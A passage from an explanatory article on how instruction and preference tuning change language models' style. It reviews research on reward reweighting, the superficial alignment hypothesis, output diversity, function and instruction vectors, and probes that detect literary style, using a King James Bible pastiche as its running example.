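The convincing responses now make up 6.07/7.07 of the total, or 86%. The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The result depends heavily on the starting point:

| Share of styled responses before | Share after |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 86% |
| 1% | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 18,000 |

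Preference training thus reweights responses that the reference model can already produce. It can make an occasional success common, but a style that the reference model almost never manages will stay rare. In practice, the one-in-a-million response in the last row is even less likely to become common, because PPO can reward only responses that the model writes during training, and this one may never appear.

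Developers can exceed this limit by repeating the process with the improved model as the new reference. With the same reward, a second round would multiply the odds by 55 again, so the two rounds together would raise a probability of one in a million to about 1 in 340. The limit is also less strict in practice because the formula assumes that the model can adjust its responses to each prompt independently, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all prompts. Rewarding good pastiches of Dickens may therefore improve or worsen pastiches of the Bible.

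Raters preferred responses from the largest InstructGPT, which had both kinds of training, to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples, so GPT-3 could already do some of what the training appeared to add. OpenAI said the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and that it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining.

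### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis is a stronger version of OpenAI's remark. It comes from LIMA, a 2023 project in which Chunting Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples. They proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, their word for the later training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users." Later that year, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of base and tuned models in the same context and found that the differences were often in what they called stylistic tokens. They also got base models to behave much like assistants by putting a few well-chosen examples in the prompt.

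In this debate, "style" means the format of an assistant's answer, such as a polite opening, numbered steps, or a "Therefore" before the conclusion, rather than the manner of Hemingway or the King James Bible. We can infer little about whether tuning improves literary imitation from a finding that it mostly changes "style".

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of the change is superficial. They froze every transformer layer of Llama 2 base models and trained only a correction to the final step, which produces the token scores, so that the predictions matched those of the tuned chat versions as closely as possible. This correction can change which words the model picks, but not what the earlier layers compute.

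On school maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model got 3.7% right, the chat version 23.0%, and the base model with the correction 14.0%. Averaged over two model sizes, the correction recovered 58% of the chat model's improvement in maths and 78% of that on a truthfulness test. With the correction, the base model also avoided toxic and unsafe responses as reliably as the chat model. The base and chat models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens of a response, where the correction removed almost all of the difference.

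One problem was to find the cost of a large order of pastries. The base model added three unit prices together and answered $203. The corrected model opened with "To find the total cost", worked through the quantities in order, and got the right subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. Much of the improvement came from writing the answer in steps, but Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning and the use of context depend on deeper changes.

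Nobody seems to have run this experiment on literary style. The correction acts on the final activation, so if that activation already encodes that the text is biblical, the correction could make "unto" more likely than "to" in biblical passages only. It could hardly produce a description of a railway platform in the style of a seventeenth-century translator unless the frozen layers had already computed most of what that description requires.

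Critics of the hypothesis have pointed out that on many tasks performance keeps improving with much more tuning than LIMA used. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that the two sides disagree partly because terms such as "knowledge" have no exact definition. They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task:

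C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given access to the model weights θ

The program may contain training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt, so its length measures all three in the same unit. The hypothesis then becomes that, with a pretrained model available, many tasks need only a short program where they would otherwise need a very long one.

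The researchers tested maths, translation and instruction following on three open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. For some of these tasks, a program of about 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. No method can compute the true minimum, so these lengths are upper limits. Pretraining made strong performance possible, but reaching it could take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. Tuning reduced that length by several orders of magnitude.

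Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test literary style either, but their measure suits it well. With a tuned model, a user often needs to add only the phrase "in the manner of the King James Bible", which is 37 characters long, whereas GPT-3 also needed a sample parody. So tuning may teach a model little about biblical prose while greatly reducing what a user must supply to get it. That is compatible with a weak form of the superficial alignment hypothesis, though the maths results count against the strong form, in which tuning changes only the format.

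### What changes inside the network

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the activations of the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer model from Google. For each text in a collection, they found the ten other texts with the most similar activations at a given layer of each version, then checked how well the two sets of ten matched. On ordinary web text, the sets matched well at corresponding depths throughout the network. On prompts designed to test instruction following, they matched much less well in the later layers.

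The tuned model seems to process ordinary prose much as the base model does, and to diverge when the input resembles a request. Wolfram and Schein suggest that the later layers may perform the functions that tuning targets, while the early ones handle basic grammar, which a model needs with or without tuning. They also mention another possible explanation, that Google trained only the later layers. The comparison covers only one pair of models. It also shows where activations differ, which may not be where the weights changed, since a small change in an early layer can have its main effect in later ones.

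*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether tuning builds new mechanisms by examining individual attention heads. It uses base and tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each prompt contains a false statement, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", and the test is whether the model then repeats the false answer or gives the one stored in its weights.

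The base models followed the false statement in 65% to 87% of cases, and the tuned models in only 22% to 37%. Yet largely the same heads controlled the choice before and after tuning. The overlap between the two sets of important heads, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was between 0.60 and 0.82. Turning down the five heads most responsible for using the prompt made the base models follow the false statement much less often, while turning down random heads in the later layers had almost no effect. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning adjusts the strength of existing heads rather than replacing them.

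That conclusion is better supported for the heads than for the connections between them, where the overlap was only 0.39 in Qwen. Qwen's overlap of heads was also at the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance for calling a circuit preserved. Earlier studies they cite found a similar mixture of preservation and change. Tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking objects in a text, and in arithmetic it kept the same components but altered their connections. Another study found the main changes in the lower and middle layers, so it isn't settled whether tuning mainly changes the late layers.

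Because a style request differs from a false claim about Messi, the heads that handle it may behave differently. Comparing instruction vectors from before and after tuning addresses more directly how a model reads a request. Still, the circuit results and the formula for p* both describe tuning as changing the weight given to things the model could already do.

### Narrower output

Reweighting has a cost: when some responses become more likely, others must become less so. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step:

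B = exp( H(Y | x) / N )

H(Y | x) is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of the response to prompt x, and N is the response's length in tokens. A model that chose among four equally likely tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 4.

Tuned models generally had branching factors two to five times lower than their base versions. The difference was greatest at the start of a response, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. For one series of models writing stories, it averaged 4.05 for the base model, 2.35 after instruction tuning and 2.17 after either PPO or DPO. At those averages, the number of plausible 100-token continuations drops from about 10⁶¹ to about 10³⁴. Instruction tuning accounted for most of the reduction in this series and in the 7-billion-parameter version of another model, OLMo-2, but DPO accounted for more in the 13-billion version.

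An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests how a few words can cause much of this. They had the base version of Llama-3-70B write responses, and whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, a much smaller tuned model supplied one word. Most of these interventions came early, and the large model's branching factor then fell. They suggest that tuning steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", which lead into predictable continuations that the base model could already produce. "And it came to pass" could plausibly lead into biblical prose in the same way.

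A lower branching factor can reflect better imitation of a style or more repetitive writing. It falls when the model assigns more probability to "cometh" over "comes", which improves a biblical imitation. It also falls if every biblical story the model writes begins on the second day of the week and ends with a warning. The branching factor only counts likely next tokens, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

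Raising the temperature doesn't easily restore the variety. On science and maths questions, looser sampling reduced accuracy by 19% in the base Llama-3-70B but by only 3% in its tuned version, which suggests that the tuned model had few alternatives left to sample. The effect was weaker in smaller models. Accuracy still fell by 20% in a tuned model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 31% in its base version.

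### The default register

Tuned models also have a default register, a recognisable style that they often keep even when asked for another. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 12,000 human texts, including fiction, news, academic articles and podcast transcripts. Each model received about 500 words from each text and had to write 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. The study used 66 features of grammar and vocabulary to compare the models' continuations with what the human authors had written next.

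The base versions of Llama 3 used most features at close to human rates. The tuned versions and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is also tuned, differed much more from human writing, consistently towards dense prose full of nouns. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at 5.3 times the human rate, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs, whatever the genre. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

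Some of these habits are the opposite of biblical style. Where the King James translators would write "and he ran unto the station, and the train was gone", GPT-4o would tend towards "running to the station, he discovered the train's departure." Reinhart and colleagues also found that GPT-4o joined clauses with words like "and" less often than people did, though the Llama models did so more often. These results are averages over modern genres, so they show the models' general tendencies, not how they would perform on a biblical request. The task of continuing a text also favours base models, because that is what they are trained to do.

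Other comparisons support the main result. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the model that best matched the range of human styles in English was a base version of Llama 3.1. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models revising people's essays cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%, whereas people revising the essays usually changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

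Base models also have their own style. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which base models wrote news with less varied grammar than human journalists. Tuning does not always exaggerate a model's habits. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the tuned version produced none in about 9,200. The sample is small, but it is a reason not to assume that all tuned models behave alike.

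The default register could come from the example responses, the raters' preferences or both. *SCAR* (2024) found that GPT-3.5's responses, which developers have used as tuning data, often shared one structure, with bullet points and similar linking phrases, while human responses varied more. Reinhart and colleagues could not identify the cause of the default register because the companies do not document their tuning.

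The formula for p* shows how a general preference can weaken a particular request. In the worked example, the biblical responses had a reward advantage of 2 and rose from 10% to 86%. Suppose the reward model has also learned to favour clear modern prose, and subtracts 1 from the reward of any response full of "thereof" and "goeth". The advantage falls to 1, the odds grow by a factor of 7.4 instead of 55, and the share of biblical responses reaches only 45%. To raise the share further, a user would need to make a more insistent request or paste in a sample, or a developer could fine-tune the model on one author's books.

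## How the request is read and stored

As a model writes the story of the missed train, its attention heads could keep attending to the words "King James Bible", or they could copy from a summary of the request formed while the model read it. Researchers test for such a summary by moving activations from a run that contains a request into a run that doesn't. If the model then carries out the request, the activations held enough information to replace the request's text.

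Nearly all these experiments use tasks with very short answers, such as giving the opposite of a word, because short answers make it easy to check whether the transfer worked. None uses a literary style.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for a summary of the task in base models that had read worked examples. A typical prompt listed pairs of opposites, then a new word whose opposite the model had to supply. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the researchers averaged the activation at the last token over many such prompts. When they added this average at layer 12 while the model read a single word with no examples, the model gave the word's opposite 24.3% of the time.

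They got better results by working with individual attention heads:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer demonstrate any task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J the researchers kept ten of 448.
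4. Add up the average outputs of those heads for the task in question.

In symbols, for a head a and a task t:

effect of a = p(right answer | shuffled prompt, a's output replaced by āₜ) − p(right answer | shuffled prompt)

vₜ = Σ āₜ, summed over the chosen heads

Here āₜ is the head's average output on task t, and vₜ is the function vector. The chosen heads are the same for every task, and only their outputs differ.

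Todd and colleagues added the vector about a third of the way up the network while the model read a word with no examples. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the much larger Llama 2 70B. They counted only words that the model handled correctly when it had ten examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

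The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word [word], it usually means", GPT-J almost never continued with the word's opposite, but with the vector it did so 67.7% of the time. With another vector, taken from examples of single English words translated into French, GPT-J completed a sentence about the word "link" with "lien" and then continued in French. The researchers added the vector at every new token, so this doesn't show that the effect of adding it once would last. It is still their closest case to a style request, because a vector from one-word examples changed the language of running text.

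To test whether a function vector is just a list of words to favour, researchers converted each vector directly into token scores, then built an artificial vector that gave the same probabilities for the top 100 words.

| Task | Words the vector favours | Accuracy with the vector | Accuracy with the artificial vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite | lesser, counterpart, wrong | 48% | 5% |
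| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris | 83% | 58% |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets | 47% | 23% |
| Present to past | received, changed, killed | 20% | 4% |

The artificial vectors did much worse, so the real ones must encode more than the words they promote most. The real vectors also lost most of their effect when the researchers added them in late layers, which suggests that a vector starts a procedure that later layers carry out. A vector for biblical prose, if one exists, might therefore make "unto" and "thou" more likely and also affect where the later layers place them.

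Some vectors can be combined by adding and subtracting them. The researchers took the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, added the one for copying the last item, and subtracted the one for copying the first. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of that task. The same method got GPT-J to translate the last word into French only 6% of the time. A train story in King James prose combines things that rarely occur together in training data, and these mixed results give little basis for predicting whether adding vectors would produce one.

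### Instructions, examples and samples

Users more often describe a task than demonstrate it. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the method to short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city", using 50 datasets. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with uninformative text of similar length and probability, which was a random sequence of tokens, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task.

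Adding vectors derived from instructions raised accuracy on prompts with no instruction or examples from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The vectors worked better in tuned models than in base models. They had little effect in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, partly because a third of the way up its layers seems to be a poor place to add them.

The 20 most important heads for instructions and the 20 most important for examples had only 7 heads in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, and only 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. The top instruction heads also had smaller individual effects than the top example heads, so the model seems to spread information from an instruction more widely across heads. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone. In some models, though, adding one vector twice helped about as much, so part of the gain may come from a stronger intervention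 and not from extra information.

Davidson and colleagues also put vectors from tuned models into the corresponding base models. Three base models came close to the accuracy of their tuned versions, while the Llama-3.2 models gained nothing or got slightly worse. Where the transfer worked, the base model could evidently perform the task once it had the right signal, but it lacked a reliable way to produce that signal from an instruction. Both instruction tuning and preference training made the vectors more effective.

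By inference, a description of the King James style and a pasted chapter of Genesis may affect the response partly through different heads, so a user who supplies both might get a better imitation than from either alone. The comparison with Todd and colleagues' experiments is loose because their examples were lists of questions and answers, and a chapter of Genesis is not. However, the heads in those experiments attended mainly to the answers, and all of a prose sample in effect serves as an answer.

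Descriptions and samples can also conflict. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave 13 models an instruction followed by up to 50 answers that disobeyed it, which the researchers had written but presented as the model's own. In one test, the instruction asked for a casual persona with emoji, while the inserted answers were formal and academic. Another test reversed the two styles. Across all tasks that called for full responses, including translation and programming, models followed the instruction 43% of the time on average, with individual models averaging from 4% to 70%. The rate for Hermes-4 70B fell to 50% or below after one contrary answer, while the rate for GPT-5.2 did so only after 43.

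Instructions scored lower, at 27%, when the required answer was a fixed word or phrase. Further tests on three models suggested that the difference came from how varied the answers were rather than from whether the model had to think about the question. Camassa and Shiller suggest that attention heads which copy earlier text verbatim can easily repeat a fixed answer but are less useful for producing a varied one. If so, a run of contrary examples should be less likely to override a request for biblical prose than a request to repeat one word. Letting GPT-5.2 reason before it answered raised its score on the full-response tasks from 57% to 92%.

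### A summary at the end of the instruction

A function vector is taken from the last token before the answer, after the model has processed the whole prompt, so it can't show whether the model summarises an instruction immediately or only when it has to produce the answer. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Patches of Nonlinearity* by examining an earlier token, the full stop or colon at the end of the instruction. They used OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, comparing the base model with the versions after instruction tuning and after both instruction tuning and DPO.

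Some of the tasks came in pairs that applied different instructions to the same words. In one pair, the model gave either the comparative or the opposite of an adjective. In another, it either gave an animal's typical colour or answered whether the animal could fly. The other four tasks were established tests, including spotting sarcasm and counting objects.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran the full prompt and saved the activations at the instruction's last token, which they call instruction vectors. They then ran the model on a filler token followed by the query, such as the name of an animal, and copied the saved activations onto the filler. Later tokens could now get information about the instruction only from that position. The right answer moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the model had stored usable information about the instruction before it processed the query.

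Copying from two layers together helped more than the separate effects of the two layers would suggest:

f(xᵢ and xⱼ together) > f(xᵢ) + f(xⱼ)

Here f is the improvement in reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top-ranked token, 1/2 for the second, and so on. Suppose, for illustration, that the right answer starts in 100th place. Copying either layer alone moves it to 20th, a gain of 0.04. Copying both moves it to 2nd, a gain of 0.49, about six times the sum of the separate gains. On the task about flying animals, copying layers 3 and 7 of the smaller model together worked well, but copying either one alone had a much weaker effect.

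Reciprocal rank exaggerates this pattern, because moving from 3rd place to 1st counts far more than moving from 100th to 50th. Two contributions that only add together in the token scores could therefore appear to reinforce each other. However, the answer's raw score showed a similar pattern, so the choice of measure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Another possibility is that the query tokens normally take information from the end of the instruction at several layers, and copying one layer restores only part of it. In either case, an experiment that tests one layer at a time could miss most of the summary.

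The summary was present before tuning. Bigoulaeva and colleagues wrote 200 rephrasings of each instruction with the help of another model and trained a linear probe to identify the task from the activations. The probe was more than 98% accurate in every version, including the base model. This evidence is limited because a probe can succeed by detecting vocabulary, and it is hard to ask for an antonym in 200 ways without using similar words. But the transfer experiments also worked in the base model, which a probe detecting vocabulary wouldn't explain.

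To find out how the model uses the summary, the researchers traced routes from each prompt token to the answer, following the strongest attention connections. In most tasks, the routes that favoured the right answer began most often at the end of the instruction. The exception was a task with a two-sentence instruction, which first asked the model to decide whether an animal can fly and then to print "yes" or "no". In that task, the routes began most often at the first full stop, where the task was already clear.

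The routes used nearly the same attention heads in the lowest layers for every instruction, but the heads used higher up varied with the instruction. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the early layers build an instruction vector in a standard way, and that this vector then determines which later circuit handles the query. This part of the study covered only the smallest models and altered nothing inside them, so it shows that the route varies with the instruction but doesn't establish that the vector causes this.

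They also argue that a base model can form the summary but needs tuning before the summary can select a circuit. Davidson and colleagues' transfers suggest otherwise, because several base models could use a vector once they had a good one. The two findings are compatible if the base model's summary contains enough information to identify the task but not in a form that the later layers use. A probe can detect any consistent difference between tasks, even one that doesn't affect the output and so couldn't serve as a working vector.

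### Forming the task when it is needed

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found the same difference between identifying a task and triggering it. They gave base versions of Gemma 3, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, worked examples in question-and-answer format. Then they copied activations from various points in the prompt into a run without examples.

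Activations from the colon just before the answer usually made the model perform the task. Activations from other punctuation and labels, such as the "Q" before each question, had almost no effect on most tasks. Yet a linear probe could identify the task almost perfectly from nearly all of these tokens once the model had read one full example. Information about the task seemed to be present throughout, but a representation that could trigger the task seemed to form only when the model had to answer.

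For two counting tasks, no single activation worked well. Even after 32 examples, the vectors restored less than half the accuracy that the examples themselves gave. Li and colleagues suggest that tasks that require a running count may depend on information at several tokens or layers, which their method couldn't transfer.

In tests with longer answers, one vector could sometimes support a series of similar steps, but when each item in a list needed a different operation, it usually covered only the first. Vectors for the later operations formed at the commas before those items, although copying these vectors alone did not restore the full ability. A model can therefore form new representations of what to do as it writes, which may matter for biblical prose that moves between narrative, dialogue and questions.

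Li and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Bigoulaeva and colleagues, because the experiments differ in too many ways. One used examples and the other instructions, and Li and colleagues copied one layer at a time, a method that would miss a summary that works only when several layers act together. A model could also store information at the end of an instruction and use it later to build a more active representation.

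The difference hardly matters at the start of the train story. In the tests with instructions, a query comes between the instruction and the answer, but here only a few formatting tokens separate "King James Bible" from the first word of the story. A summary at the end of the request is therefore also just before the answer. The difference becomes important several hundred tokens later, when the heads may be using either the original summary or one the model has formed since.

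*How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) reports on probes trained on three tuned models to detect whether a response followed its instruction, across nine tasks that included writing in a formal or informal register. The probes were at chance on the formatting tokens before the response and reached 85% to 95% during it. The responses had been collected beforehand, partly from other models, and half of them broke the instruction. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the tokens before a response could not reveal whether a ready-made text would comply. One would therefore expect chance performance there even if the model had planned its own response in detail, so the result is not evidence against an early plan.

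Rocchetti and Ferrara found that a probe trained on all nine tasks together did worse than most probes trained on one, and that probes for one task often failed on another. They see little sign of a general instruction-following signal and propose that models coordinate many separate skills. An earlier study, *Do LLMs internally "know" when they follow instructions?*, found a single dimension linked to success, and changing it made models follow instructions more often. Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes detected word counts in the first few layers but register only in later ones, so a request that specifies both verse length and archaic diction may rely on different layers for each.

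### From reading to writing

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, looked for the depth at which a model no longer needs the words of the instruction. One of their prompts lists two entries, "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", and asks for the value of "glyph". One layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the word "glyph" with those from an otherwise identical prompt that asked for "fruit", and counted how often the answer changed from "sigma" to "orange".

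In three tuned Llama models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, the swap often changed the answer when made in the early layers, but almost never when made beyond a certain layer, which the researchers call the onset. By that depth, the model had evidently copied the relevant information from the keyword to other tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter model, swapping the activation at the prompt's last token had almost no effect before the onset and a moderate effect after it, as expected if the information had moved there.

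The onset stayed at about the same depth when the model had to do two things in order, such as look up a value and then give its first letter. So the model doesn't seem to need extra layers to read a more complicated instruction, although every answer was a single word. In a long response, each new token is processed from the first layer up, and the early layers could attend to the words "King James Bible" again. The onset is a depth within the network, not a point in the text after which the request no longer matters.

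In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to style by studying open-ended responses. Their six instructions concerned format, such as writing entirely in capitals, avoiding commas or including a title. For each instruction, they computed a vector from the difference between activations with and without it. Then they copied the weights of single components from a tuned model into its base version and measured how far the base model's activations moved towards that vector.

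For the instruction to write in capitals, they found three stages in Llama-3.2-3B:

- In the early layers, certain MLP neurons, the individual units of an MLP, helped to create the signal. Copying the tuned weights of these neurons into the base model restored much of the behaviour.
- In the middle layers, attention heads collected the signal and passed it on. They paid much more attention to the words of the instruction than the same heads in the base model did. Disabling a few of them badly damaged performance, but copying them alone into the base model restored little of it.
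- In the later layers, other neurons turned the signal into output. They favoured recognisable kinds of token, whereas the early neurons were harder to interpret.

The same order appeared for all six instructions, but the most important components differed between them. This is some evidence that a model processes requests in a general way but uses different parts of the network to carry out each one. However, Sun and colleagues chose these six because the other instructions in their test set did not produce strong enough vectors. A rule such as "use capitals" also applies to every word alike, whereas biblical prose requires different choices for verbs, pronouns and conjunctions.

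### How a name could become many features

The name "King James Bible" leads the model to use "unto" and numbered verses, although neither is part of the name. This could happen in at least three ways, which could work together.

The model might break the name into separate features as it reads, so that the summary already has one component for archaic verbs, another for joined clauses and another for verse numbers. This would fit Rocchetti and Ferrara's picture of many coordinated skills. The components could probably be removed separately, and removing the one for archaic verbs might leave a story with numbered verses but modern verbs.

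Alternatively, the summary might identify the book without listing its features, and later layers would supply them as they became relevant. "Cometh" would then become more likely only where the sentence needed a verb for a singular subject. The weights would already hold the features from pretraining, so the summary could be quite small. Function vectors seem to work somewhat like this, because they trigger procedures in later layers that cannot be explained by the words the vectors most strongly promote.

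The request might also influence the text mainly at the beginning, by making an opening such as "And it came to pass" likely. The model could then continue in the style of that opening, much as a base model does. In that case, a model that lost access to the request after the first verse would still write fairly convincing biblical prose.

No published experiment appears to have traced a named author or book through a language model to separate these possibilities. In a related study, *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, Kim and Jurgens (2026) prompted a language model to write texts using 1,010 style features in 26 categories, then trained a second system to recover a suitable request from a numerical representation of each text's style. A separate network produces that representation from the finished text, so the results can't show how the writing model turned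 the request into those features.

Applying the methods of Bigoulaeva and colleagues to a style request would test this directly. Researchers could save the activations at the end of "in the manner of the King James Bible", copy them into a run that asks only for a story about a missed train, and count the archaic verbs, old pronouns and numbered verses in the result. If these features always appeared together, the summary would probably represent the book as a whole. If copying different layers or directions produced different features, the model would more likely have separated them before it started writing.

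## How style appears in the model's activations

A model could store a style in a summary of the request, in the text it has produced so far, or in both. By verse 12 of the train story, the model has processed eleven verses of biblical prose much as it would process a pasted chapter of Genesis. Experiments on a model's activations as it reads styled text are therefore also relevant to how it writes. Several of these experiments use real literature, unlike the experiments on instructions.

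### What a probe can show

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative:

score = w · h + b

Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, then measure accuracy on held-out examples. High accuracy means that the activations contain information that separates the classes, but this information may not correspond to the labelled property, and the model may not use it.

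Suppose an activation has only two numbers, a and v. The number a is 1 if recent verbs ended in "-eth", v is 1 if the text has verse numbers, and each is otherwise 0. Suppose also that the later layers compute the log odds of "cometh" against "comes" as 4a − 2. A probe that used only v could tell Bible chapters from modern novels every time. But changing v from 1 to 0 would not affect the next word, while changing a from 1 to 0 would shift the odds from about 7 to 1 in favour of "cometh" to about 7 to 1 against.

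*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that compare authors. It uses probes to measure whether features such as sentence length, punctuation and hedging are available at each layer. It describes a probe's success as necessary but not sufficient for the model to use the feature. "Necessary" is a little too strong, since later layers can use information in a form that a linear probe would miss.

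### Telling *Silas Marner* from *Mrs Dalloway*

Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a prompt?*, looked for literary style in Llama-3.2-1B, a base model with 16 layers. They cut novels from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, into chunks of equal length, up to 128 tokens, ignoring sentence boundaries. They ran each chunk through the model and kept only the activation at its last token, which might be a comma or part of a word. Any information in that activation about earlier tokens must have come through attention heads.

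A linear probe then classified chunks of text as coming from George Eliot's *Silas Marner* or Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*. Its accuracy passed 90% with longer chunks and deeper layers. Accuracy was much lower for very short chunks and in the first layers, where the activation still mostly reflects the last token. The pattern was the same in three other base models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and probing Qwen3-14B also worked well on a different pair of novels.

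A more flexible probe, a small neural network, picked the correct book from 13 by seven authors about 75% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. One of the books is in French, which makes it easy to identify, so accuracy on the English books is probably a little lower. When the probe was wrong, it tended to confuse books by the same author. The table gives the paper's normalised confusion rates.

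| Author | Books | Confusion within the author | Confusion with other authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawthorne | *The House of the Seven Gables*, *The Scarlet Letter* | 45.6% | 3.3% |
| Woolf | *Night and Day*, *The Voyage Out* | 44.8% | 2.1% |
| Austen | *Emma*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Sense and Sensibility* | 37.5% | 1.5% |
| Twain | *Life on the Mississippi*, *Roughing It* | 13.3% | 2.3% |
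| Melville | *Moby-Dick*, *Pierre* | 6.6% | 2.1% |

Sarfati and colleagues also tested how much of the activation the probe needs. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. In the test with Eliot and Woolf, accuracy levelled off once the probe had about 16 of these directions, out of 2,048 dimensions. A linear probe needs only one direction to separate two books, so this result doesn't mean that literary style has 16 dimensions. It shows that the separating direction lies within the main directions of variation, so the difference between the books is not a minor feature of the activations.

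### Style, or names and subject?

The researchers take the confusion between books by the same author as a sign that the activations encode style, because the books have different subjects. But in the table, some pairs of books differ in subject much more than others.

The probe often confused Austen's three novels with one another, which are all about courtship among the English gentry, but rarely confused Melville's two, *Moby-Dick*, about a whaling voyage, and *Pierre*, a family drama on land. This would be expected if the probe relied partly on subject, although the two Melville novels are also written differently.

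Another problem is that the researchers left names in the text. Their sample chunks from *Silas Marner* include the hero's full name and a "Mr. Macey", as well as two mentions of a loom.

In another test, Sarfati and colleagues shuffled the tokens. The probe still distinguished Eliot from Woolf 97% of the time when every token moved independently, 95% when blocks of four stayed together, and 92% with blocks of 32. An early version of their paper concluded that the main signal might be lexical rather than syntactic, but that word order does affect the activations, since probes could separate texts shuffled to different degrees. Shuffled text also keeps its topic words, such as "loom" in *Silas Marner*, so the probe may be detecting subject matter as well as style.

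The translation test is harder to interpret. A probe trained to tell Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* from Hugo's *Ninety-Three* in French scored 79% on the French text and 82% on the English translations, which it had never seen, so what it learned cannot depend on French spelling or words. It scored only 63% to 65% on pairs that included Zola's *Germinal*, so it had learned something specific to the first two books. The probe could have learned a narrative style that survives translation, but translation also preserves characters, places and events, so content is at least as good an explanation.

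To control for topic, Sarfati and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write nineteenth-century-style fiction on the same six topics, including sailing, marriage and guilt. Linear probes on Llama's activations could distinguish the two models' writing, and could also distinguish Woolf's writing from GPT-4.1's imitation of it. The comparison between the two models is the paper's best evidence that the probes detect style, because both models wrote on the same topics. The probes could still be relying on character names, though, since each model may reuse certain names across topics.

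Some of the words that distinguish one book from another are part of its style. A probe that detected biblical prose by "unto" and "thereof" would be detecting part of what the user asked for. Other words, like "loom", come from a book's subject, and a model imitating the book's style shouldn't use them when it writes about a missed train. Sarfati and colleagues show that one activation can contain enough information from a short passage to identify its book, but their tests don't measure how much of that information would carry over to a new subject.

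### Keeping the content fixed

The French writer Raymond Queneau told one story, a trivial quarrel on a bus, in 99 styles. His countryman Félix Fénéon wrote news items on all sorts of subjects in one terse, ironic style. Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, took 73 texts from each and had GPT-4o rewrite them, putting Queneau's stories into Fénéon's style and Fénéon's items into Queneau's many styles. This gave four groups:

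| | One style | Many styles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One topic | Queneau rewritten | Queneau's originals |
| Many topics | Fénéon's originals | Fénéon rewritten |

They converted every text into a vector with each of twelve embedding models, which represent a whole text as a single list of numbers. For each group X of N texts they then measured the average distance from its centre c:

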